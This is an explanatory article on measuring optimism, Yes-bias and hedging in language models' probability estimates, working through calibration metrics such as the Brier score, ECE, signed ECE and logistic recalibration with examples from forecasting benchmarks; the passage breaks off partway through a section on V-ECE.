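# Measuring Optimism and Pessimism in Language Models' Probability Estimates

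## What it means for a probability estimate to be optimistic

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of an event, such as a clinical trial finishing on time or a new product selling. People and programs then act on these estimates. A directional bias is an average error in one direction across many estimates, and optimism is its best-known form.

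In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave sixteen language models a case in which a neighbourhood clothing store is deciding whether to start selling online. The owner has basic computer skills and knows something about social media but has never run an online store. A few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The model has to give the probability that the online channel becomes profitable, as a whole number from 0 to 100.

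Suppose the channel costs $10,000 to set up and brings in $20,000 if it works and nothing if it fails. Going online is then profitable on average when the chance of success is above 50%. If the real chance is 45% and the model's answer is 55%, the owner expects to gain $1,000 but should expect to lose $1,000. The error does not change the decision for a shop with a real chance of 20%, because an answer of 30% still leads it to stay offline. But shops whose real chance is between 40% and 50% all go online when they should not. If the answers were instead ten points too high for some shops and ten too low for others, they would also mislead some owners, but the errors would roughly cancel in a forecast of how many shops succeed. When every answer is ten points too high, that forecast is too high by ten shops in every hundred.

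### Getting a probability out of a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore obtain a forecast in two main ways. They can ask the model for a number, called the stated or "verbalised" probability, or they can ask a Yes/No question and read the probability the model assigns to the token "Yes".

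Forecasting research mostly uses the probability a model states. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual practice as treating a reply of "I estimate a 20% chance" as a forecast of 0.2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used this method, asking three models for a single probability between 0 and 1 on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

The token route needs a little arithmetic. The model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary, so "Yes" and "No" need not add up to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore rescales them:

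P(Yes) = p("Yes") / (p("Yes") + p("No"))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and the rest to other tokens, its forecast is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the same paper uses stated probabilities instead.

A model may also assign more probability to one answer token than to another regardless of what the tokens mean. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the letters A and B as answers, with A meaning "True" in a random half of the cases and "False" in the rest. Swapping the letters under a fixed statement changed the probability of the same answer so much that the experiments kept the randomisation throughout. This effect is especially important when measuring directional bias, because a raised default probability for the token "Yes" looks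 exactly like a forecast that events will happen.

Stated and token probabilities can disagree, and the token probability of the same answer can change with the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token probabilities of fixed answers after different preceding text, using five open models and four question-answering datasets. After the bare question, the average score was 0.149 overall and was below the share of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average was 0.732 and was above the share of correct answers in all 20. Whether the models appeared underconfident or overconfident therefore depended on the preceding text. The study used factual questions, so the size of the difference may not carry over to Yes/No forecasts.

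The relative reliability of stated confidence and token probability can also depend on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was clearly less reliable than token probability on a multiple-choice test in African languages, while the two were about equal in English. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) ask that every evaluation declare which signal it tests. They also point out that users and the programs that act on a model's output receive only the text. Claims about the advice people receive should therefore be tested on the stated number.

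### Resolved questions, base rates and calibration

The phrase "the real chance is 45%" needs explaining, because a shop's online channel either becomes profitable or doesn't, and neither result proves that an estimate of 55% was wrong.

A forecasting question asks whether an event will occur by a set time. Two examples from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) are whether the official report for March 2026 would show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% in US consumer prices, and whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. Before the outcome is known, the model gives a probability p that the event will occur. A resolved question is one whose outcome y is known, where y is 1 if the event occurred (Yes) and 0 if it did not (No).

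Evidence about p comes from groups of resolved questions. If 45 in 100 events happened among those to which the model gave about 55%, its forecasts for that group were about ten points too high. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. The "real chance" of a single shop means the frequency among comparable shops, and its accuracy depends on which shops are chosen for comparison.

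The base rate is a natural benchmark for probability estimates. It is the share of events of a given kind that happen or, for a set of questions, the share that resolved Yes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and compared the models' forecasts with the base rate in each group of questions. Calibration measures only whether the probabilities are at the right level. A forecaster who knows nothing except that 30% of the questions resolve Yes, and who answers 30% every time, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which events are more likely.

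A model's own documentation probably won't show whether its estimates are optimistic. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none included calibration. Where researchers do report calibration, they often measure confidence that an answer is correct, and a model can be overconfident in this sense without being optimistic. For example, a forecast of 20% counts as 80% confidence in No. If No is right only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident by 20 points, even though it gave the event too low a chance, since the event happened 40% of the time.

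### Yes-bias, outcome optimism and overextreme forecasts

Both words cover several errors in ordinary use. Three of them need separate names.

**Yes-bias** means giving too high a probability to whatever the question describes, whether good or bad. Its opposite is No-bias. **Outcome optimism** means giving too high a probability to outcomes that are good for the people concerned, and too low a probability to bad ones. Its opposite is outcome pessimism. **Overextreme** forecasts are too far from 50%, and **hedged** forecasts are too close to it. Both kinds of forecast are too high for some events and too low for others, so neither is a directional bias.

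The figures below are invented. Each pair of lines shows one error in its pure form, for a group of similar shops.

| Error | Event in the question | Forecast | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | The online channel becomes profitable | 60% | 50% |
| | The shop closes within five years | 40% | 30% |
| Outcome optimism | The online channel becomes profitable | 60% | 50% |
| | The shop closes within five years | 20% | 30% |
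| Overextreme | The shop keeps most of its regular customers | 90% | 75% |
| | The shop doubles its sales | 10% | 25% |

The error d is the forecast minus the frequency, and v is +1 when the event is good for the people concerned and −1 when it is bad. Yes-bias is the average of d, and outcome optimism is the average of v × d. In the Yes-bias lines, d is +10 both times, while v × d is +10 and then −10, which averages to zero. In the optimism lines, v × d is +10 both times and d averages to zero. In the overextreme lines, both averages are zero. If every question in a test describes something good, v is always +1 and the two averages are equal, so the test cannot separate Yes-bias from optimism.

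Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that a patient will die, when 60% of such patients die. Here d is +20 and v is −1, so the forecast is both Yes-biased and pessimistic. It is also further from 50% than the frequency is, so a model that makes overly extreme forecasts but has no directional bias could also have produced it. If the question is instead about survival, the same judgement becomes a forecast of 20% against a frequency of 40%, which is No-biased but still pessimistic by 20 points. Reversing the question changes the sign of the Yes-bias but not the sign of outcome optimism. Distinguishing Yes-bias, pessimism and overextremity requires many questions, with good and bad events among both the likely and the unlikely ones.

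The researcher also has to decide what v is. The choice is clear for the patient, and a 4% rise in consumer prices is bad for most households. But a Ventura victory was good for Ventura's supporters and bad for the opponents. On a question like that, a researcher can measure Yes-bias, but outcome optimism is undefined until the researcher specifies whose interests count.

### Unrealistic optimism in people

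The idea comes from psychology. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from those of their classmates. On the whole, they rated their chances above average for good events, such as owning a home and living past 80, and below average for bad ones, such as lung cancer and a heart attack before 40. Any one student may well be right to expect better than average, but the whole group cannot be, since the average of everyone's chances is the average chance.

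Tali Sharot, a neuroscientist, later studied how such a belief persists after people learn the facts. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people to estimate their chance of experiencing each of 80 misfortunes, showed them the average chance for someone like them, and asked again in a second session. In the paper's illustration, a person who guesses 40% for cancer and learns that the average is 30% lowers their estimate to 31%, while a person who guesses 10% and sees the same average raises theirs only to 14%. Fifteen of the 19 participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. On half the trials, the experimenters asked for the chance of *not* experiencing the event, so that a peculiarity in how people handle high and low percentages would not be mistaken for optimism, a precaution that tests of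 language models also need.

Researchers still dispute how much of this is really optimism. In *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, Kruger and Burrus asked students about good and bad events, including common and rare ones of each kind. The students tended to rate themselves likelier than average to experience common events, good or bad, and less likely to experience rare ones. Whether an event was desirable had a much weaker effect. Weinstein's good events were mostly common and his bad ones mostly rare, a combination that makes this tendency look like optimism.

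Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, show that even people with perfect foresight would appear optimistic on this test. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Suppose everyone knows their own fate and rates their risk on the customary scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get lung cancer answer +3, the other 94% answer −1, and the mean is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism. In five studies that controlled for such artefacts, Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism.

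Replication can't show whether a result is an artefact, because artefacts replicate too. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Why it won't happen to me* records that a 2020 study reproduced a 1984 finding by Weinstein on comparative risk, with weaker effects. The updating result is a separate claim and has been criticised on its own. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* reports that this result held up in all three tests its critics had suggested, for good events as well as bad.

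Even if human optimism bias were undisputed, that wouldn't settle whether language models are optimistic. Weinstein's students compared themselves with their classmates, and Sharot's participants considered their own risk of cancer. A model forecasting for a clothing store has no such personal stake in the answer. It may have learned optimistic estimates from human-written text, but its developers then trained it further, which could have made its estimates more or less optimistic. Using their own score, Cho and Koshiyama classed fourteen of their sixteen models as optimistic and two as pessimistic, but they had no matched group of people for comparison. Because the direction differs between models, researchers have to test each one. Don Moore's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* (2026) makes a fair comparison with people by giving both the same task. People and models guess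 how others answered a survey, then estimate how well they and others did.

### Two routes to a measurement

One way to tell whether forecasts are optimistic is to compare them with outcomes. This requires many resolved questions and gives the error in percentage points. It doesn't work for Cho and Koshiyama's clothing store, which is fictional and so has no outcome to compare with a forecast.

The other method compares a model's answers with each other. The online channel either becomes profitable or doesn't, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. If a model gives 65% for one and 50% for the other, its errors total at least 15 points, and we can tell this without knowing the outcome. But a model that gives 55% for success and 45% for failure passes this check even if only 45 shops in 100 succeed.

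## Why leaderboard scores can miss a one-sided error

Most published comparisons of forecasters use outcomes to report how good the forecasts are overall, but not whether they tend to be too high or too low. The usual scores are accuracy, AUC, the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). An invented example shows how each score responds when every forecast is too high.

Suppose 200 shops are thinking of selling online, split into two groups of 100. In group A, the online channel becomes profitable for 60 shops, and a model gives each shop a 70% chance of this. In group B, it becomes profitable for 20 shops, and the model gives each a 30% chance. A calibrated forecaster would have given 60% and 20%, so each of the model's forecasts is ten points too high.

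### Accuracy and AUC

A researcher computes accuracy by turning each forecast into an answer, Yes at 50% or above and No below it, and taking the share of answers that are correct. The model answers Yes for group A and No for group B, and is right 60 and 80 times respectively, so its accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The calibrated forecaster's forecasts of 60% and 20% produce the same answers, so its accuracy is also 70%.

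A bias changes accuracy only when it moves a forecast across the 50% threshold. If 45% of a group succeeded and the model gave each member a 55% chance, it would predict success for everyone and be right for 45% of them. A calibrated forecaster would predict failure and be right for 55%.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. The example has 80 successes and 120 failures, which make 9,600 pairs. In 4,800 of them, the success is in group A and the failure is in group B, so the success has the higher forecast. In 800 the order is reversed, and the other 4,000 are ties. AUC is therefore (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so adding ten or twenty points to all of them doesn't change it.

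### The Brier score and two versions of ECE

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. For group A the model scores 0.6 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.25, and for group B the same calculation gives 0.17, for an average of 0.21. The calibrated forecaster scores 0.24 and 0.16, for an average of 0.20. The bias therefore raises the average Brier score by only 0.01.

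To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten percentage points wide, and finds the absolute difference in each bin between the average forecast and how often the events happened. The researcher then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Researchers use the name ECE for two different quantities.

ECE on P(Yes) uses the probability that the event happens. The model's gaps are ten points in both groups, so its ECE is 0.10.

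ECE on the favoured answer compares the model's confidence in whichever answer it prefers with how often that answer is right. For group A, the model is 70% confident in Yes, and Yes is right 60% of the time. For group B, a forecast of 30% means 70% confidence in No, and No is right 80% of the time. All 200 forecasts land in one bin with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 70%, so the ECE is zero. The model's forecasts are too high in both groups, which makes it overconfident about group A and underconfident about group B by the same amount. These errors cancel completely because 70% and 30% are equally far from 50%. With other forecasts, the cancellation can be partial or absent.

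Three faulty forecasters are set beside the calibrated one below. The overextreme forecaster gives 70% to group A and 10% to group B.

| | Calibrated | Ten points too high | Ten points too low | Overextreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for A and B | 60%, 20% | 70%, 30% | 50%, 10% | 70%, 10% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
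| ECE on P(Yes) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ECE on the favoured answer | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean signed error | 0 | +10 points | −10 points | 0 |

Only the mean signed error, the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, tells all of these errors apart. For the forecaster who is too high it is 50% − 40% = +10 points. (The 70% accuracy of the forecaster who is too low depends on counting a forecast of exactly 50% as a Yes. Counted as a No, it brings accuracy down to 60%.)

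A low ECE on P(Yes) can still rule out a large one-sided error. This ECE is never smaller than the size of the mean signed error, because dropping the minus signs from a set of gaps cannot lower their average. An ECE of 0.03 on P(Yes), for example, rules out an average error of ten points in either direction on those questions. A high ECE on P(Yes) does not show whether the errors lean toward Yes, toward No or neither way. A low ECE on the favoured answer does not rule out a large one-sided error, so a reader needs to know which version a paper reports before interpreting it.

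### What a uniform shift costs

The rise from 0.20 to 0.21 does not depend on the numbers in the example. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to an event with outcome y, and then adds b to the forecast. The squared error becomes

(p + b − y)² = (p − y)² + 2b(p − y) + b²

Averaged over all the questions, the first term on the right is the old Brier score, and the middle term is 2b times the old mean signed error. A calibrated forecaster's mean signed error is zero, apart from chance, so the middle term disappears and the shift adds b² to the score. A shift of five percentage points adds 0.0025, ten points adds 0.01 and twenty adds 0.04. Because b is squared, a downward shift adds as much as an upward shift of the same size.

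By the same formula, subtracting a constant from every forecast can lower a forecaster's Brier score by at most m², where m is its mean signed error.

Real forecasts can't all move by the same amount, since a forecast of 97% can rise by only three points. If a bias is b in the middle of the scale but shrinks near 0% and 100%, it worsens the average score by less than b².

### ForecastBench and FutureEval

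ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on Yes/No questions about events that have not yet happened. Half its questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and half from data series such as share prices. It compares the AI systems with a group of superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101, where lower is better. By early 2026 the scores were 0.086 and 0.103, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds report in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. A uniform bias of 13 percentage points would be enough to raise a score from 0.086 to 0.103. The same post introduced the Brier Index, which ForecastBench now displays instead of the Brier score. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so a perfect forecaster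 scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. A uniform bias of ten percentage points would lower the superforecasters' index by about 1.7 points, and a bias of five would lower it by about 0.4.

The superforecasters' lead over AI systems has since become too small to establish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first among the AI entries. Tests of whether AI entries were as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for that system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, none low enough to reject equal accuracy. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned a new human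 round for autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the scores on market questions from the public data as they stood on 11 August. ForecastBench adjusts these scores by subtracting the squared error of the market price, so a negative number means better than the market. Cassi's system scored −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The superforecasters scored −0.0173, with an interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The gap is 0.0047, less than half of what a ten-point bias adds to a score, and each interval is more than three times as wide as that addition. Either side could have a ten-point bias and make up for it by telling likely events from unlikely ones a little better, and the standings would not show it.

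On market questions, entrants on the main leaderboard also receive a recent market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison.) Dominus compared the benchmark's own runs with and without the price. The median Brier Index was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. A forecast that stays close to the market price takes on any directional bias the market has, and it is weak evidence of how the model would answer without a price, as it must when a shop owner asks a chatbot about online sales.

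FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus, compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 season, the bots scored −1.25 points per question against the professionals, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a summer score of −0.26, with a p-value of 0.935. A year earlier, the bots were 20 points behind.

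Metaculus computes these points with a logarithmic rule rather than the Brier score, so b² does not apply to them. The rule takes 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the model from the shop example played against the calibrated forecaster, it would gain 15.4 points whenever a group A shop succeeded and lose 28.8 whenever one failed, an average loss of 2.3. In group B the average loss would be 2.6. With a bias of ten percentage points, the model would therefore lose about 2.4 points per question, which is more than the gap in either 2026 season but less than the margin of error in spring. The loss is larger on rare events. A forecaster who gives 12% to events that happen 2% of the time loses about seven points per question, while the Brier penalty is still 0.01.

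### KalshiBench

Calibration benchmarks may be a better place to look for a directional bias. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade on future events. Nel tested five models from late 2025 on 300 of these questions, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Of these, 40% resolved Yes. Each model had to answer Yes or No and then rate its confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was "yes".

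Nel does not report the average forecast next to the base rate, but the published bins and answer counts are enough to calculate it. The last three columns below come from that calculation.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average number scored as P(Yes) | Yes answers | Numbers of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 44% | 109 | 123 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 61% | 81 | 222 |
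| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 52% | 72 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.395 | 80% | 69 | 299 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 67% | 96 | 257 |

The models' accuracies are within five points of each other, but the largest ECE is more than three times the smallest. Nel concludes that all five are overconfident and that extended reasoning, which GPT-5.2-XHigh used most heavily, makes calibration worse.

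Claude's average forecast was about four points above the base rate, a difference that chance can easily produce with 300 questions. Most of its ECE comes from forecasts that were too extreme. Events to which it gave less than 10% happened 19% of the time, and events to which it gave more than 90% happened 70% of the time. These errors are in opposite directions, so they largely cancel in the average.

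GPT-5.2's large apparent Yes-bias probably arose because the benchmark scored the model's confidence in No as the probability of Yes. Its forecasts averaged 80%, while 40% of the events happened. Yet it answered No to 231 of the 300 questions. A No answer should come with a probability of Yes below 50%, but only one of the 231 did.

Another pair of Nel's figures supports this reading. Among the 104 questions where GPT-5.2's number was above 90, the event happened only 34% of the time, but Nel counts just 28% of the answers at that confidence level as wrong. Both figures can be true only if many of those answers were No.

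If that is what happened, the sign of the error may be the opposite of what the table suggests. Suppose GPT-5.2 was about equally confident in its Yes and No answers, 80% on average. Its average probability of Yes would then be 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 34%, six points below the base rate. The true figure depends on the model's average confidence in each kind of answer, which can't be worked out from the published totals. Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek also gave far more numbers of 50 or above than Yes answers, so their ECEs and the ranking of the five models by calibration are doubtful for the same reason.

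Comparing confidence with accuracy avoids the problem, because 80% confidence in No is 80% confidence however the number is scored. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. Qwen's gap was slightly larger, at 16 points, and Claude's was between four and five. Nel's general finding of overconfidence therefore holds, meaning the models were wrong more often than their stated confidence implied. But this overconfidence does not mean that they overestimated how likely events were. GPT-5.2 answered Yes 69 times, while 121 of the events happened.

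KalshiBench asks about sports, elections, company news and cryptocurrency prices, and nobody has labelled the outcomes as good or bad for the people concerned. Without those labels, even a correctly calculated average forecast would show only a Yes-bias or a No-bias, not outcome optimism.

### What a proper score is good for

The Brier score does penalise directional bias, by design. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24, a forecast of 70% has 0.25, and a forecast of 100% has 0.40. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 60% would have an expected error of 0.48 and a forecast of 100% only 0.40, so forecasters would do best by exaggerating.

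The Brier Index has a slight form of this problem, because for a single question it reduces to the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute first described the index as strictly proper, but acknowledged the error after a reader corrected it. The problem doesn't affect the leaderboard's order, because the index is computed from the average Brier score and ranks forecasters in the same order as that average.

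A small penalty can also be justified. In the clothing store example, a successful online channel brings in $20,000. Suppose set-up costs are spread evenly from nothing to $20,000 across many such shops. A shop with a real chance of 45% should pay up to $9,000, but if the model estimates 55%, the owner will pay up to $11,000. Only the one shop in ten whose set-up cost lies between those figures wrongly opens a channel, and it loses $1,000 on average, so the bias costs an average of $100 across all shops. With a bias of twenty points, twice as many shops make this mistake and each loses twice as much, which raises the average cost to $400. The harm grows with the square of the bias, as the Brier penalty does, so the Brier score weighs directional bias about right for someone choosing one model for many unrelated decisions.

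This no longer holds when people add forecasts together. If a bank lends to many such shops and sums the model's probabilities, the error in the total is proportional to the bias, not to the square of the bias. It also doesn't hold when most cases are close to a single threshold, such as a rule to fund every project with a chance above 50%.

The Brier score is much less useful for finding out what is wrong with a forecaster. All three faulty forecasters in the table above score 0.21, but each needs a different correction. One needs ten points subtracted from every forecast, another needs ten points added, and the third needs its forecasts moved towards 50%. Subtracting ten points from the forecasts that are already too low would worsen that forecaster's score from 0.21 to 0.24.

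The same ambiguity appears in real results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, reports that recalibrating bots' forecasts, by fitting a curve from the stated probabilities to the outcomes, improved their Brier score on binary questions by 0.016. Correcting a uniform bias of nearly 13 points could produce an improvement of that size, but so could correcting overextreme forecasts that had no lean towards Yes or No.

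## Measuring the error against known outcomes

Once every question has resolved, a researcher can find out which way the forecasts err and whether a lean towards Yes or No causes the error. The researcher first calculates an average, then plots a curve and finally fits a line, because each step can reveal an error that the previous one misses.

### Mean signed error

Take N resolved questions with forecasts f and outcomes y, where y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Then

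mean signed error = average of (f − y) = average forecast − base rate

If the average of forecast minus outcome (f − y) is positive, the forecasts were too high on average, and if it is negative, they were too low. The calculation doesn't require bins or a 50% threshold. For events marked as good (v = +1) or bad (v = −1), the average of v × (f − y) measures outcome optimism.

For rare events, it also helps to look at the ratio of expected to observed events. If forecasts average 4% for events that happen 1% of the time, the mean signed error is only three percentage points, but the expected number of events is four times the number that occur. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts are too high. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) includes this ratio among the 82 measures it describes.

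Forecasts can have a mean signed error of zero and still be wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as the overextreme forecaster's did in the shop example. A positive value does not prove a Yes-bias either, and the curve shows why.

### The calibration curve and signed ECE

To see where on the scale the errors are, a researcher sorts the forecasts into bins and plots one point per bin, with the bin's average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of its events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means forecasts in that range were too high, and a point above it means they were too low. With a Yes-bias, all the points lie below the diagonal. Hedged forecasts produce points below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right, while overextreme forecasts produce the reverse.

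Some researchers place each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the average forecast. Lane advises against this because it can mislead. Suppose most of a model's forecasts between 0% and 10% are 2%, and 2% of those events happen. Plotting them at the 5% midpoint makes the forecasts look three points too high, although they are exactly right.

Signed ECE condenses the curve into one number that keeps the direction of the error. Lane gives it in the same form as Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*:

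signed ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × (frequency − average forecast)

Signed ECE subtracts forecasts from outcomes, the reverse of the mean signed error, so a negative value means the forecasts are too high. Apart from the sign, the two are the same number. A bin's average forecast times the number of forecasts in it is the total of those forecasts, so adding up the bins gives the total of all outcomes minus the total of all forecasts, divided by N, wherever the bin edges are. The model that was ten points too high for every shop has a signed ECE of −0.10 and a mean signed error of +10 points, and a paper that reports both is reporting the same finding.

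Sumler and colleagues point out that a signed ECE near zero can mean either good calibration or errors that cancel, so it should appear next to the ordinary ECE. The pair is more useful than either number alone. ECE on P(Yes) adds up the gaps where forecasts were too high and the gaps where they were too low, while the mean signed error subtracts the second from the first. It follows that

too-high part = (ECE + mean signed error) / 2

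too-low part = (ECE − mean signed error) / 2

The overextreme forecaster has an ECE of ten points and a mean signed error of zero, so overestimates and underestimates each contribute five points to the ECE. For the forecaster who was always too high, overestimates contribute all ten points.

Readers have to check which probability a signed ECE is based on. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for accuracy minus confidence in the favoured answer, so a positive value means underconfidence. In its tests of image and text classifiers, this number was usually about as large as the ordinary ECE, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident at almost every confidence level. But it is zero for the model whose estimates were ten points too high for every shop.

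### When hedging looks like a Yes-bias

Suppose 80 events each have a true probability of 10% and another 20 each have a true probability of 90%. A model can tell the two groups apart but is too cautious, so it gives 30% to the unlikely events and 70% to the likely ones. About 8 of the 80 and 18 of the 20 will happen, for a base rate of 26%. The average forecast is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%, so the mean signed error is +12 points.

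However, the model pulls every forecast 20 points towards 50% rather than leaning towards Yes. The error is positive only because most of the events were unlikely. If 80 events had a 90% chance and 20 had a 10% chance, the same pull would give an error of −12 points, and with 50 of each the error would be zero. The +12 points are still a real error for anyone who adds up these 100 forecasts, but they don't predict the error on the next set of questions.

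To separate a shift from hedging, a researcher can fit a line to the forecasts and outcomes on the log-odds scale. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability x is ln(x / (1 − x)). It is 0 at 50%, −0.85 at 30% and −2.20 at 10%, with the same values but positive at 70% and 90%. The line is

logit P(Yes) = α + β × logit(forecast)

Logistic regression finds the intercept α and the slope β that make the observed outcomes most probable. A calibrated forecaster has α = 0 and β = 1. A slope above 1 means the forecasts are hedged, since the true log-odds are further from zero than the stated ones, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. In the example, the line maps stated log-odds of −0.85 and +0.85 to true log-odds of −2.20 and +2.20, so the intercept is 0 and the slope is 2.20 / 0.85, or about 2.6, correctly showing that the error is pure hedging.

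A Yes-bias gives a negative intercept and a positive mean signed error. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the fitted log-odds for such forecasts equal the intercept, α. If α is negative, events given a 50% forecast happen less than half the time, so those forecasts are too high. Lane's review reverses the sign and interprets a positive intercept as overconfidence.

The table compares the hedging model with two others on the same 100 events.

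| | Hedged towards 50% | Shifted towards Yes | Hedged towards the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast when the true chance is 10% | 30% | 23.5% | 16.5% |
| Forecast when the true chance is 90% | 70% | 96% | 64% |
| Mean signed error | +12 points | +12 points | 0 |
| Intercept α | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Slope β | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The first two models have the same mean signed error but different fits. The third model shows why the intercept is not enough on its own. It pulls its forecasts towards 26%, the share of events that happen, so they are right on average. Its intercept is still +1.0, because the intercept describes the error at a forecast of 50%, which would be too low for this model. When the slope is far from 1, the intercept and the mean signed error measure different things, so a researcher should report both. The clearest sign of a Yes-bias is a slope near 1, a negative intercept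 and a positive mean signed error.

Researchers also have to fit the slope and intercept together. Some fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept, which gives about −0.63 for the first model. That looks like a Yes-bias because an intercept fitted this way measures the same thing as the mean signed error and has the same weakness.

The fit assumes that a straight line describes the error, so it can miss the error in a model whose forecasts are accurate up to 60% but far too high above that. It also can't use forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, because their log-odds are infinite. Researchers usually move such forecasts slightly inwards, for example to 0.5% and 99.5%. If a model gives many of these forecasts, the slope depends on how far they were moved.

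### Yates's decomposition and V-ECE

Two other methods split a score into parts, and a reader may take one of the parts for a measure of Yes-bias. Yates's decomposition, named after the psychologist J. Frank Yates, divides the Brier score as follows:

Brier = Var(y) + (mean f − mean y)² + Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, y)

Var(y) depends only on the base rate. The squared term is the mean signed error squared, so it gives the size of that error but not its direction. Var(f) measures how much the forecasts vary, and the covariance measures how much higher they are for events that happen than for events that do not.

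The model hedged towards 50% has a Brier score of 0.192 + 0.014 + 0.026 − 0.102 = 0.130. The model shifted towards Yes scores 0.192 + 0.014 + 0.084 − 0.186, or about 0.105. The bias term is 0.014 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish hedging from a shift. The last two terms can help, because a calibrated forecaster's covariance with the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts. The covariance is 1.1 times the variance for the shifted model and twice the variance for the hedged model, so the hedged model's forecasts vary too little for the information they contain. The decomposition is most useful for judging how much of a bad score comes from an average error.

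Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence. Write c for the true frequency of events that receive forecast f, and let s be +1 when f is above 50% and −1 when it is below. Then

overconfidence = average of max(0, s × (f − c))

underconfidence = average of max(0, s × (c − f))

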